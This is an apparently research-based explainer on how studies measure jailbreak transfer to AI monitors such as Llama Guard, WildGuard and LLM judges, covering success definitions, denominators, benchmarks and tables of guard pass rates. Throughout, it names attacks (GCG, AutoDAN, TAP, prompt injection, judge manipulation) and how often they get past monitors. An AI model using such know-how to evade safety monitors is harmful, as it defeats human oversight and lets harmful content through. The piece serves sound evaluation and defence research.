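# Why reported rates of jailbreak transfer to AI monitors differ between studies

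## What it means for a jailbreak to transfer to a monitor

A jailbreak is an input written to make an AI model produce content that its safety training or rules should prevent. Companies train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but jailbreaks defeat that training often enough that many companies add a monitor, a separate AI system that checks the chat model's inputs or outputs. The chat model being checked is called the target model.

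Researchers test whether jailbreaks developed on one model also get past a monitor that was not used to develop them. Published transfer rates range from a few per cent to nearly 100 per cent. Some of that variation reflects real differences in the quality of the monitors and the strength of the jailbreaks, but much of it comes from how each team set up its test and counted the results.

### Monitors and where they sit

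One of the two main forms of monitor is the guard model, a classifier that labels a prompt or a response as safe or unsafe and is often a small language model. An early example is Llama Guard, a fine-tuned version of the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. It treats classifying the user's prompt and classifying the AI's response as separate tasks, according to *Enhancing Adversarial Attacks through Chain of Thought* (2024). Newer guard models work the same way but are trained on more data. Alibaba trained its Qwen3Guard series on 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses, according to *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning models.

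An LLM judge is a general language model instructed by an ordinary prompt to grade or approve another model's output. The judge in *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate a desktop computer, is typical. It receives the user's instruction, the agent's planned actions and the current state of the screen, and returns "allow" or "block". *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines such a judge as a function, R = P_θ(X, C). The verdict R depends on the material X under review, the model's parameters θ, and the context C, which holds the instructions, the criteria and any worked examples. If two teams give the same language model different instructions, they are therefore attacking different judges.

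A monitor can check an exchange at several points. A pre-model guard reads only the prompt, and if it flags the prompt, the user gets a refusal and the target model never runs. A post-model guard reads the prompt and the answer together, which takes more computing time but provides more evidence. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a prompt that Llama Guard 2 classified as safe when it read only the prompt, although the target model then gave a harmful answer. *SoK*, a survey of guardrails by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), adds a third option, in which the monitor inspects the target model's internal states during generation. This usually requires access to the model's weights. LLM judges mostly check a finished answer, or an action that an agent has planned but not yet carried out.

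A monitor can have more than two possible verdicts. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), the monitor chooses between allowing, warning, asking for review and refusing, and a warning leads to a more cautious answer. A jailbreak that draws a warning has only partly succeeded, so testers have to decide how to count it.

### Transfer

To test transfer, a researcher takes an attack developed on one model, the source model, and runs it unchanged on a different system. A direct attack is developed on the same system it is scored against. Transfer matters because an attacker can develop a jailbreak on a model whose weights are public and then use it on a commercial system that offers only a chat window. The idea predates chat models, and *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) traces it to research on deceptive inputs for image classifiers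 and simple statistical models.

Cai and colleagues give a formal definition. A prompt p transfers from an original model f_orig to a new model f_new when

c(f_orig(p)) ∧ c(f_new(p))

holds, where ∧ means "and" and c is a criterion for a successful jailbreak, such as a safety classifier or a human annotator. So the definition already has a judge inside it, and two teams with different criteria can disagree about whether the same prompt transferred.

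Transfer is erratic even between ordinary chat models. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran 10,329 adversarial prompts on 20 open-weight models and compared all 380 ordered pairs. Jailbreaks transferred more predictably when they worked strongly on the source model and when the two models had similar internal representations of ordinary prompts. No pair of highly similar models showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer.

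However, similarly trained models do not always have the same weak spots. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared 91 jailbreak templates on one-billion-parameter models that shared their training data and safety training and differed only in the random seed of the original training run. The template that worked best on one model was also the best on the other in only 27% of pairs. The figure was 67% for models that shared an original training run and differed only in the order of the examples in the later training stage. Results from attacks developed on a single source model therefore depend partly on chance in that model's training.

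An attack can also become more effective when it transfers. *SoK* (2026), a later survey with the same short title as Wang and colleagues' paper, built prompts on four source models and ran them on three others. Several attacks succeeded more often, on average, on the new models than on the source models. The survey's explanation is that weaker models without comparable safeguards are easier to break.

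Unlike transfer between chat models, transfer to a monitor cannot be measured with the same criterion c on both sides, because a chat model fails by giving a harmful answer, while a guard model fails by attaching the label "safe". Wang and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful only if the guard allows the exchange and the target model's response is judged harmful. Leaving out the second condition can change the result a great deal. With Llama Guard reading prompts ahead of the chat model Llama-3-8B, 70.4% of their attacks passed the guard but only 22.7% ended in a harmful answer.

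Jailbreaks may carry over to guard models, because a guard model often comes from the same family of language models as the model it protects. But Angell and colleagues tested only chat models, so their finding about similarity may not hold for a model retrained as a classifier.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that some studies use "transfer" for attacks tried on new harmful requests, while others use it for attacks tried on a new model. A study can test one kind of transfer without testing the other.

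### One model, two jobs

The success judge is the person or tool used to decide whether the target model's answer was harmful. It may be a list of refusal phrases, a classifier, a language model or a human reader. It is separate from the monitor, which is the system being tested.

The distinction between a monitor and a success judge is harder to keep in practice because the same models serve as both. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) observe in *Know Thy Judge* that safety judges underpin both the benchmarks researchers run before release and the guardrails that operate afterwards. WildGuard, an open guard model, is one of the monitors Wang and colleagues attack, with GPT-4o as their success judge, whereas Chang and colleagues use WildGuard as the success judge. Cai and colleagues use Llama Guard 2 in both roles in one paper, first to label responses as harmful when they measure transfer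 and later as one of the guards they compare.

Confusing the monitor with the success judge can reverse a result. Eiras and colleagues altered a set of model responses and found that WildGuard then labelled every harmful one as safe. If WildGuard is the monitor, the guard pass rate (the share of attacks that the monitor labels safe) is 100%, and the protection has failed completely. If WildGuard is the success judge, the same error produces an attack success rate (ASR) of zero, because no harmful answer counts as a success, and the target model looks perfectly robust.

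The problem is worse when the same model serves as both monitor and judge in a single measurement. Suppose a tester places a guard model after the target model and then uses the same guard, with the same settings and no randomness, to classify the delivered answers as safe or harmful. The guard has already labeled every delivered answer "safe", since it would otherwise have blocked it, and it will give the same label again. The measured success rate is therefore zero, whatever the answers contain. Cai and colleagues avoid this by keeping the two uses in separate experiments.

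Success judges also count some harmless responses as successful attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges performed close to chance, and that false alarms accounted for much of the reported success of some attacks. The human labels cover only responses that an earlier automated judge had flagged as harmful, so the sample consists of difficult cases and leaves out everything that judge had passed as harmless. The study is therefore good evidence that attack success rates can be inflated, but much weaker evidence about how often a deployed guard lets harmful content through, even though one of the four judges, Llama Guard 3, also serves as a guard.

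Some recent experiments make the separation explicit. *ADVERSA* (2026) gives separate roles to an attacking model, a victim model and a panel of judges. The attacker never receives the judges' scores, and the logs flag any round in which a judge and the victim are the same model.

### What a reported rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, ask when it makes sense to compare two attack success rates. They begin with an example from medicine. Suppose that in a trial, 40% of patients on the standard treatment are alive after three years, compared with 65% of those on a new one. These percentages describe the patients in the trial, but doctors want to know about future patients. For that purpose, the percentages are estimates of the probability of survival in the wider population, which nobody can observe directly. Statisticians call that probability the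 estimand.

The same logic applies if a new jailbreak succeeds on 65% of harmful requests and an older one on 40%. Those percentages describe one set of tests, but the claim that the new jailbreak is better is about the underlying probabilities of success. It also assumes that those probabilities capture what "better" means, whereas judging a treatment might require considering side effects and cost as well as survival.

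On this view, a comparison is sound if it meets two conditions. Conceptual coherence requires the two estimands to be comparable. Two-year survival on one drug and three-year survival on another are not, however many patients take part, and Chouldechova and colleagues find that jailbreak studies often make comparisons of this sort. Measurement validity requires each rate to measure its estimand accurately. A confidence interval can't show that either condition is met, because it describes only the variation that comes from a limited sample, and a larger sample doesn't fix a test that measures the wrong thing.

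Four components determine what a rate estimates. The success criterion specifies what kind of response counts as undesirable. The distribution of goals is the population of harmful requests the tester wants to draw conclusions about. The conditions cover the attacker's resources and information, including whether the attack is direct or transferred. Aggregation is the rule for combining individual attempts into a single figure, for instance by counting a goal as achieved if any of fifty attempts works.

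An actual experiment has only stand-ins for some of these. A finite list of prompts represents the distribution of goals, and a success judge represents the criterion. A poor stand-in causes measurement error. A bad criterion is a different kind of fault. Chouldechova and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of a rule that any response containing the word "hibiscus" is unsafe, which a tester could apply perfectly and still learn nothing about safety.

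Chouldechova and colleagues argue that using the same test procedure is neither sufficient nor necessary for a fair comparison. If a developer has trained its latest model on a benchmark's questions, running that benchmark on the old and new versions no longer compares them fairly. A study of toxic speech in Canada, on the other hand, needs different procedures for English and French to measure the same thing in both.

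For monitors, the two conditions separate two problems that are easily confused. If one study reports how often a guard labelled attacks safe and another reports how often users ended up with harmful answers, the estimands differ, and measuring either one more accurately won't make the figures comparable. If both report harmful answers but one study's success judge raises many false alarms, the estimands match but one of the measurements is inaccurate. That inaccuracy can be corrected if someone has measured the judge's errors.

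Not every jailbreak test has to meet this standard. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt work that sets out to show that a weakness exists, where a single convincing example is enough. The conditions apply once somebody sets one rate beside another. By then the tester has already made a series of choices, roughly in this order:

1. what counts as success, and which attacks or goals belong in the denominator;
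2. which harmful requests to use, and which jailbreaks to apply to them;
3. how to set up the monitor, including its instructions, its threshold for "unsafe" and its position;
4. how much randomness to allow in the models' answers (the "temperature" setting), and how many attempts each goal gets;
5. which success judge decides whether a response was harmful;
6. which model versions to record, and how to notice if a vendor changes one without saying so.

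## Defining success and choosing the denominator

Suppose a team develops 1,000 jailbreaks on a source model and 400 of them succeed there. The team sends those 400 to a different system, a target model protected by a monitor, and counts the other 600 as failures. The monitor labels 120 of the 400 safe, and in 60 of those 120 cases the target model also gives a harmful answer. This one run supports four different transfer rates:

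| What counts as success | Out of all 1,000 attacks | Out of the 400 that worked on the source model |
|---|---|---|
| The attack passed the monitor (120) | 12% | 30% |
| It passed and drew a harmful answer (60) | 6% | 15% |

None of the four is wrong, but someone who read "6%" in one abstract and "30%" in another would probably conclude that the second monitor was five times as likely to miss a jailbreak.

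### The rates as formulas

For each attack i, let s_i be 1 if the attack succeeded on the source model, g_i be 1 if the monitor labelled the exchange safe, and h_i be 1 if the target model gave a harmful answer. Each is 0 otherwise. With N attacks, the main definitions are:

- guard pass rate = (1/N) Σ g_i
- end-to-end success rate = (1/N) Σ g_i h_i
- pass rate given source success = Σ s_i g_i / Σ s_i
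- end-to-end rate given source success = Σ s_i g_i h_i / Σ s_i

The first two formulas do not use the source result s_i, so to measure an ordinary guard pass rate, the team in the example would have to send the monitor all 1,000 attacks, including the 600 that failed on the source model. If 330 of those 600 passed, the guard pass rate would be 450 out of 1,000, or 45%, instead of 12%. This could easily happen because a prompt too garbled for a chat model to act on may also look harmless to a guard.

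*SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines end-to-end success by what the user receives. When the guard blocks a prompt, the user receives a fixed safe message, so the attack automatically counts as a failure.

Some papers report the same quantities under other names. *DecipherGuard* (2025) reports a "defence success rate" against jailbreaks of 92.09% for its own guard and 57.65% for the best comparison guard. Subtracting each from 100% gives guard pass rates of about 8% and 42%. These rates do not measure how often a chat model behind either guard would have given a harmful answer.

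### Which attacks to divide by

Papers that define a transfer rate explicitly still use different denominators. In *JailBound* (2026), the transfer success rate is the share of all attacks optimised on the source model that succeed on the new model, whether or not they worked on the source. An attack that failed on the source but works on the new model therefore counts as a transfer.

Cai and colleagues describe their rate as the proportion of successful jailbreaks that carry over from a large model to small ones, which suggests dividing by the number of jailbreaks that succeeded on the large model. Their formula instead takes, for each prompt in a set I, the share of the small models' responses for which both the large and the small model gave an unsafe answer, and then averages these shares. The description and the formula agree only if every prompt in I succeeded on the large model. If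 the set also includes prompts that failed, the formula gives a lower number, which in the opening example is 12% instead of 30%.

The success rate also depends on whether a study counts goals, prompts or responses. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that the usual attack success rate is a fraction of goals, not of responses. One attack they tested translates each request into four languages, so 50 goals produce 200 responses. If exactly one translation worked for each goal, the success rate would be 100% of goals but 25% of responses. Angell and colleagues count prompts. They combined each of 313 harmful requests with 33 jailbreak strategies, which gave 10,329 inputs. Counting the requests for which at least one strategy worked would give a much higher rate from the same responses.

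A related problem arises when an attacker writes a new prompt for each defence. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, distinguish between two defences failing on the same harmful request and failing on the same prompt. If the attacker optimises separately against each defence, both may fail on the request "write a phishing email" even though neither prompt would have worked against the other defence. This overlap shows that an attacker can get the same requests past both defences, but it is not evidence that prompts transfer between them. Alotaibi and Ahmed report that an earlier version of their paper confused the two kinds of failure, describing defences as failing on the same inputs when the inputs differed by design.

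### Both rates on the same guards

The 70.4% and 22.7% quoted earlier come from Wang and colleagues' guardrail survey, which reported both rates for every guard and attack. The researchers tested nine guardrail methods, some in more than one version, with two open-weight chat models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the less resistant Vicuna-13B. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. Only a 5 counted as a successful attack, so a detailed harmful answer that scored 4 counted as a failure. This rule lowers the end-to-end rate but doesn't affect how many prompts an input guard lets through.

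The nine attacks fall into three groups according to where the prompts came from:

- IJP (jailbreaks collected from the internet), MultiJail (harmful requests in Bengali) and ActorAttack (conversations over several turns) are fixed sets. Every guard and both target models received the same prompts.
- For GCG, AutoDAN and DrAttack, Wang and colleagues tailored the prompts to the target model. Every guard in front of that model then received the same prompts.
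- TAP, LLM-Fuzzer and X-Teaming adapt during the attack, so each guarded system received different prompts.

The table gives results, in per cent, for Llama-3-8B with the original Llama Guard, which was built on Llama 2. For the output guard, the pass rate and the end-to-end rate are the same in every row.

| Attack | Prompts | Harmful answers, no guard | Passed input guard | Harmful answers, input guard | Either rate, output guard |
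|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJP | 1,000 | 7.8 | 56.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| MultiJail | 315 | 4.4 | 95.2 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| ActorAttack | 600 | 22.7 | 96.7 | 22.0 | 22.3 |
| GCG | 100 | 13.0 | 39.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| AutoDAN | 100 | 2.0 | 48.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| DrAttack | 100 | 10.0 | 84.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| TAP | 100 | 13.0 | 46.0 | 14.0 | 15.0 |
| LLM-Fuzzer | 100 | 49.0 | 68.0 | 45.0 | 39.0 |
| X-Teaming | 100 | 91.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 96.0 |
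| Average of the nine | | 23.7 | 70.4 | 22.7 | 22.5 |

When the guard screens inputs, the two rates differ because the target model has its own safety training. Llama Guard let through 95.2% of the Bengali requests, but Llama-3-8B gave a top-scoring harmful answer to only 4.4% of them. That share was the same without the guard, so the guard had no measurable effect on these requests. Over the nine attacks, adding the guard lowered the average from 23.7% to 22.7%. A reader who saw only the 22.7% would credit Llama Guard with protection that came almost entirely from Llama-3-8B.

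For output guards, the pass rate equals the end-to-end success rate because Wang and colleagues count a pass only when the target model gives a harmful answer and the guard misses it. A refusal that the guard correctly labels safe does not count. If they had counted every output labelled safe, the pass rate for the Bengali requests would probably have been close to 100%, because almost none of the outputs were harmful enough to count.

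The pass rates of input guards and output guards in Wang and colleagues' study measure different things. They name the output version of GuardReasoner, a guard model that reasons before it decides, as the best guard by pass rate (14.1%, against 28.0% for the input version). The input version is slightly better by end-to-end rate, at 13.5% against 14.1%. They suggest that the output version overlaps with the target model's own refusals. The difference in how pass rate is defined for the two guard types is enough to explain why the ranking reverses.

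The averages for the guard models and for SelfDefend, which prompts a language model to check the input, show the same pattern on both target models:

| Guard | Llama-3-8B: passed | Llama-3-8B: harmful answers | Vicuna-13B: passed | Vicuna-13B: harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.7 | – | 64.9 |
| Llama Guard, input | 70.4 | 22.7 | 80.2 | 50.6 |
| Llama Guard, output | 22.5 | 22.5 | 50.3 | 50.3 |
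| Prompt Guard, input | 59.7 | 16.3 | 59.6 | 34.3 |
| SelfDefend, direct prompt, input | 42.5 | 16.0 | 43.3 | 24.0 |
| SelfDefend, intent prompt, input | 36.1 | 15.0 | 37.2 | 19.9 |
| WildGuard, input | 35.2 | 14.3 | 35.2 | 18.5 |
| WildGuard, output | 15.8 | 15.8 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| GuardReasoner, input | 28.0 | 13.5 | 27.4 | 15.6 |
| GuardReasoner, output | 14.1 | 14.1 | 19.2 | 19.2 |

### How much of this is transfer

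Only GCG, AutoDAN and DrAttack test transfer in the strict sense, from the target model to a guard that played no part in developing the attack. GPT-4o wrote the DrAttack prompts, but Wang and colleagues tailored them to each target. The fixed sets have no single source model. The adaptive attacks are direct attacks because they were run against the complete guarded system. TAP therefore used different prompts with and without Llama Guard, which helps to explain why it did slightly better with the guard in place.

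Llama Guard's results differ greatly between groups of attacks. For the three attacks tailored to Llama-3-8B, an average of 57.0% of prompts passed Llama Guard on inputs and 7.3% ended in a harmful answer. For the three adaptive attacks, the averages were 71.3% and 50.0%. The headline harmful-answer rate of 22.7% averages both groups together with the fixed sets, and X-Teaming alone accounts for about ten of those percentage points.

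The headline average also gives each attack equal weight, although IJP has 1,000 prompts and GCG has 100. Pooling all 2,515 prompts lowers the end-to-end rate from 22.7% to about 15% and raises the pass rate from 70.4% to about 73%. Equal weights make sense if each attack stands for a type of threat. Pooling is justified only if the mix of prompts resembles what a deployed system would receive, and nothing suggests that it does.

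The GCG results show the effect of restricting the denominator to attacks that worked on the source model, which here is also the target. On Llama-3-8B, 13 of the 100 GCG prompts produced a harmful answer without a guard, and 10 did so with Llama Guard checking inputs. Assuming those 10 are among the 13, the transfer rate given source success is 77%. On Vicuna-13B, the corresponding counts are 89 and 37, so the rate is 42%. Llama Guard therefore looks worse on Vicuna by the end-to-end rate (37% against 10%) but better by the rate given source success (42% against 77%). The guard pass rate is 39% on both models.

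The conditional figure for Llama-3-8B is also very uncertain because its denominator is only 13 attacks. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 92%. Conditioning on source success generally has this drawback, since a source model that resists more attacks leaves fewer to test the monitor with.

### The case for each rate

The main argument for the guard pass rate is that it isolates the monitor. An input guard receives no input from the target model, so the target cannot affect its verdict on a fixed set of prompts. Llama Guard passed 56.3% of the IJP prompts, 95.2% of the MultiJail prompts and 96.7% of the ActorAttack prompts regardless of the target model. The end-to-end rate for IJP, however, was 6.2% on Llama-3-8B and 19.4% on Vicuna-13B. Two laboratories that used different target models could compare their pass rates for a shared set of prompts, but not their end-to-end rates.

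The pass rate is also easier to measure, because researchers don't need to run the target model or judge whether its answers were harmful. It has fewer sources of error too, since the success judge's mistakes don't affect it.

The weakness of the pass rate is that it counts attacks that would never have done any harm. Alotaibi and Ahmed placed a simple filter that looks for unusual tokens in front of Vicuna-7B and tried 100 harmful requests in three forms. The filter blocked none of them, so its pass rate was 100% each time. But the share that led to a harmful answer was 7% for the plain requests, 32% when they added one reused suffix, and 74% when they optimised each prompt separately.

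The end-to-end rate measures what an operator cares about: how often a user would get harmful material out of the whole system. It cannot be calculated from the separate rates for the guard and the target model. For GCG on Llama-3-8B, multiplying the 39% of prompts that passed Llama Guard by the 13% that worked without a guard gives about 5%, but the measured rate was 10%. The multiplication assumes that passing the guard and jailbreaking the target are independent, which was not true for these prompts.

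Alotaibi and Ahmed found a similar gap when they combined six safeguards. They first attacked each safeguard separately and counted the requests on which all six failed, which suggested that 47% of attacks on the combined system would succeed. When they attacked the combined system directly, 57% succeeded.

However, an end-to-end rate is weak evidence about the monitor unless the same attacks have also been run without it. If the prompts are fixed and the guard only blocks, the end-to-end rate can't exceed the unguarded rate, apart from random variation in the target's answers. No such guard in front of Llama-3-8B could score much above 4.4% on the Bengali requests. A guard that alters the prompts can raise the rate. In Wang and colleagues' tests, SmoothLLM, which runs the target model on altered copies of each prompt, raised the rate for the ActorAttack prompts from 22.7% to 89.3%. With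 an output guard, the unguarded run also shows how much the guard caught. Llama-3-8B gave about 14 harmful answers to the 315 Bengali requests without a guard and about 13 with Llama Guard checking outputs. The guard therefore seems to have stopped only one harmful answer in 14, even though the end-to-end rate was just 4.1%.

A run with no safeguard also helps readers interpret transfer rates. Alotaibi and Ahmed took prompts optimised against each of seven safeguards and tried them on the others. With the guard model excluded, the prompts succeeded 71.7% of the time on the safeguard they were made for and 69.5% on the rest. These similar rates are weak evidence of transfer, because the safeguards provided hardly any defence. The same prompts succeeded 73.5% of the time with no safeguard, and four of the seven safeguards let almost every prompt through and returned the target's answer unchanged.

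To make their results comparable with other studies, researchers should therefore publish counts: how many attacks they ran, how many worked without the monitor, how many got past it, and how many did both. Readers can then calculate whichever rate they need.

### How strong the selected jailbreaks were

Two studies that measure transfer only for jailbreaks that succeeded on the source model can still select very different attacks. A jailbreak that works on that model once in ten tries and one that works every time may both count as "successful".

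Angell and colleagues measure this difference directly. They drew ten responses from each model for every prompt, and a success judge scored each response from 0 (harmless or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request). They call the mean of the ten scores the jailbreak's strength, μ, and the highest of the ten its success, δ. Their transfer rate is then

T(τ) = the average of δ(p, target) over all prompts p with μ(p, source) ≥ τ

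where τ is a threshold that they varied from 0.5 to 0.9. Raising τ removes the weaker jailbreaks from the denominator. Since stronger jailbreaks transferred more often in their data, particularly between similar models, a study that keeps only the strongest should expect a higher rate.

In the opening example, suppose that 100 of the 400 successful attacks had a strength of at least 0.9 on the source model, and that 60 of these passed the monitor, as did 60 of the other 300. The pass rate given source success is then 30% if the team includes all 400 attacks and 60% if it includes only the 100 strong ones.

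T(τ) is hard to compare with other transfer rates for two reasons. It averages scores rather than counting successful prompts, so a value of 0.6 could mean that 60% of the prompts worked perfectly or that all of them worked moderately well. It also uses a stricter standard for the source than for the target, because a prompt must do well on average on the source to be selected but needs only one good response out of ten to score highly on the target.

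Angell and colleagues compared 380 model pairs using a different measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a prompt that worked on the target had a higher strength on the source than a prompt that didn't. A value of 0.5 means that source strength doesn't predict transfer, and 1 means that it separates the two groups perfectly. AUROC measures how predictable transfer is, so it can be high whether 5% or 60% of the prompts transfer.

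Choosing a more robust source model also filters out attacks that work only on weaker models. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tests prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material an AI agent reads and meant to divert it from its task. It defines transfer as the share of tasks hijacked on a source model that are also hijacked on a target. The injections that worked on the most robust model were roughly a subset of those that worked on weaker ones, so they transferred well. Those that worked on DeepSeek-R1, one of the less robust models, transferred only 39.1% of the time on average.

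Some of this asymmetry comes from the choice of denominator. If a robust model is jailbroken on 10 tasks out of 100 and a weak model is jailbroken on the same 10 and 40 more, dividing by the source model's jailbroken tasks gives a transfer rate of 100% from the robust model to the weak one and 20% in the other direction. Dividing by all 100 tasks gives 10% both ways.

Neither Angell and colleagues nor the web-agent benchmark tested monitors, and strong jailbreaks may not get past guards more easily. Wang and colleagues' figures for the IJP prompts imply opposite results for two target models, if each model gave the same answers with and without Llama Guard. About 79% of the prompts that worked on Llama-3-8B passed the input guard, compared with 54% of those that failed. On Vicuna-13B, about 41% of the working prompts passed, compared with 70% of the others. This may be because Vicuna-13B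 complies with many blatant requests that a guard recognises, whereas a prompt has to be better disguised to work on Llama-3-8B. Whatever the reason, selecting attacks by their success on a source model can make a guard look either worse or better.

### Raised scores and flipped verdicts

Researchers studying LLM judges must also choose what counts as success, because many of these judges return something other than "safe" or "unsafe". Al Masoud and colleagues distinguish pointwise judging, where the judge assesses one item, from pairwise judging, where it compares two, and listwise judging, where it compares more. The judge may return a score, a ranking or a selection, so an attacker can succeed by raising a score or by changing a decision.

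Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, measured both. They took deliberately poor answers to ordinary tasks such as translation and summarisation, inserted text meant to influence the judge, and compared the judge's verdicts before and after. These tests concern answer quality, not harmful content, but the same choice of definition arises when a judge decides whether to approve an output.

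For pointwise judging on a ten-point scale, they calculate for each answer

d_i = 0.1 × (score after − score before) − (quality after − quality before)

where a separate automatic measure supplies the quality, from 0 to 1. The attack succeeds if d_i is greater than zero. The second term is there so that an answer which really improved doesn't count as manipulation. It also means that an attack can "succeed" without raising the score, if it damages the answer and the judge fails to notice.

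For pairwise judging, the judge compares the poor answer with a good reference answer twice, once in each order. The attack's success rate is the share of these comparisons in which the judge fails to choose the reference. On machine translation, the strongest attack, which combines several simpler ones, succeeded against the same four judges 94.55% of the time by the pointwise definition and 51.06% by the pairwise one.

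The pairwise formula does not subtract the mistakes a judge would have made without an attack. A judge that always picked whichever answer came first would score 50% even with no attack. Interpreting the 51.06% therefore requires a result for the unaltered answers, just as interpreting an end-to-end rate requires the unguarded run.

The pointwise rate ignores how far the score moved. Averaged over seven attacks, GPT-5 had a success rate of 82.82%, but its average shift, d, was only 0.118, or a little over one point out of ten. The choice of measure also changes which of the ten judges in that comparison appears most robust. GPT-4o had the smallest average shift, but JudgeLM-13B had the lowest success rate, at 62.26% compared with 71.26% for GPT-4o.

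For a judge that works as a monitor, the flipped verdict is the closest equivalent of a guard pass. If the judge approves any output that scores at least t, the rate is

flip rate = (outputs scoring below t before the attack and at least t after it) / (outputs scoring below t before the attack)

The denominator excludes outputs the judge would have approved without the attack. Suppose an attack raises the scores of all 100 bad outputs from 3 to 5. If success means raising the score, the attack's success rate is 100%. The flip rate is zero if the judge approves outputs scoring 7 or higher, because the monitor still blocks all 100, but it is 100% if the approval threshold is 5.

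## Choosing the harmful prompts and the attacks to test

Every rate in the previous section is a percentage of a list of attacks. Most researchers take that list from a public benchmark, and their choice of benchmark can greatly change the result. In one comparison, a guard missed 2% of the harmful items in one dataset and 74% in another.

### What the common benchmarks contain

AdvBench, the list of harmful requests released with the GCG attack, is repetitive. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, counted 24 requests about bombs. A guard that recognises that one subject gets all 24 right, so the list provides less information than its length suggests.

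HarmBench combines harmful requests with ready-made attacks. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) samples 210 items from it, split equally among ten methods. These include GCG, AutoDAN, TAP and "DirectRequest", which is the plain request with no attack added. The attacks target chat models that are several years old, such as Vicuna, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, so they are transfer attacks when used on a monitor tested today.

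HarmBench's total score also measures more than one trait. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) found that no single underlying trait could account for chat models' responses to its items. Two models with the same total may therefore refuse different kinds of request. The paper did not cover guard models, but guards with the same total could differ in the same way.

JailbreakBench's core list has 100 harmful requests and 100 benign ones. These requests don't include jailbreaks, so a tester who wants them has to add them.

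In-the-wild collections contain prompts that real users wrote. The prompts in JailbreakHub come from Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing sites. JailbreakChat was a website where users voted for the jailbreaks that worked, and ToxicChat comes from logs of real conversations with a chatbot.

Suleymanov and colleagues ran the same guards on samples from eight datasets. They report recall, the share of harmful items that a guard flagged. Subtracting recall from 100% gives the share it missed, which is the guard pass rate for harmful items:

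| Dataset | Items | Contents | Llama Guard 3 missed | WildGuard missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBenchM | 50 | Answers to modified AdvBench requests, all confirmed harmful by experts | 2% | 0% |
| XSTest | 180 | Harmful prompts and harmless ones with similar keywords | 11% | 0% |
| HarmBench | 210 | Ten automated attack methods | 13% | 5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 180 | Answers graded by severity | 15% | 3% |
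| JailJudge | 300 | 14 hazard categories, many complex prompts | 16% | 3% |
| WildGuard's own data | 445 | 15 categories, including benign | 39% | 13% |
| BeaverTails | 150 | Exchanges labelled by the harmfulness of the answer | 48% | 19% |
| ToxicChat | 270 | Real conversations labelled for toxicity and jailbreaking | 74% | 41% |

WildGuard does better than Llama Guard 3 on every dataset, and both do worst on the same three. But a reader who compared WildGuard's result on ToxicChat with Llama Guard 3's result on HarmBench would conclude that WildGuard missed harmful prompts about three times as often.

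The datasets differ in too many ways for the table to show why the results vary. AdvBenchM contains only clear-cut cases, because experts confirmed that every attack had succeeded. ToxicChat contains whatever users typed, and its definition of toxicity may differ from the one Meta trained Llama Guard to apply.

### Plain requests, jailbreaks and empty templates

*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) divides a malicious prompt into two parts, written as x = e | p. The exploit, e, is the text meant to defeat the model's safety training, and the payload, p, is the harmful request. A benchmark can supply the exploit, the payload or both, and each version tests a monitor on something different.

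Testing a payload alone shows whether the monitor recognises a forbidden subject when the user states it openly. A monitor that misses it has failed, but the miss is not evidence about transfer because no jailbreak was involved. Testing the full prompt e | p shows whether the monitor still recognises the request inside a jailbreak. An exploit alone contains no harmful request. A detector built to spot jailbreaks should still flag it, but a guard built to classify harmful content could reasonably label it safe.

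Many collected jailbreaks are of this last kind. Piet and colleagues removed duplicates from JailbreakHub and sorted the remaining 2,674 prompts, partly by hand and partly with keyword searches. They found 866 general-purpose jailbreaks with no payload and only 72 with one. The other 1,736 included role-play stories written to draw out explicit content, harmful requests with no jailbreak, harmless prompts and instructions for the person using the prompt. Some of these are harmful, and the researchers discarded them only because they wanted jailbreaks that would work with any request. But a tester who sent all 2,674 to a content guard and counted every "safe" verdict as a successful attack would get a badly inflated pass rate. Piet and colleagues inserted a different harmful request into each empty template.

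Even with complete prompts, a guard may miss a request because the jailbreak hid it or because the guard would not have flagged the original request either. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a dataset built from the safety policies of real platforms and industries, separates these causes by reporting attack success rates only for items that all five guards under attack had correctly flagged in their original form. A miss on one of these items comes from the attack or from random variation in the guard's verdict. However, this selection probably favours the requests that are easiest to recognise, and attacks may be more effective on the rest.

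### Requests that are not harmful

Some benchmarks include prompts that a monitor has no reason to block. Chu and colleagues compiled 160 "forbidden questions", ten in each of 16 categories, based on the usage policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. They selected some from earlier datasets and generated others, and two people checked that each question violated the policy for its category. Chat models still answered many of them without any jailbreak. The success rate ranged from 31% on Llama 2 to 52% on Vicuna, and in some categories it was between 80% and 94%.

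Chouldechova and colleagues read the questions to see whether the models were really that unsafe. The "Adult Content" category includes requests for tips on using adult dating apps and for explanations of how adult websites charge subscribers and how performers manage their online presence. The companies' policies can't reasonably be read as forbidding answers to these questions.

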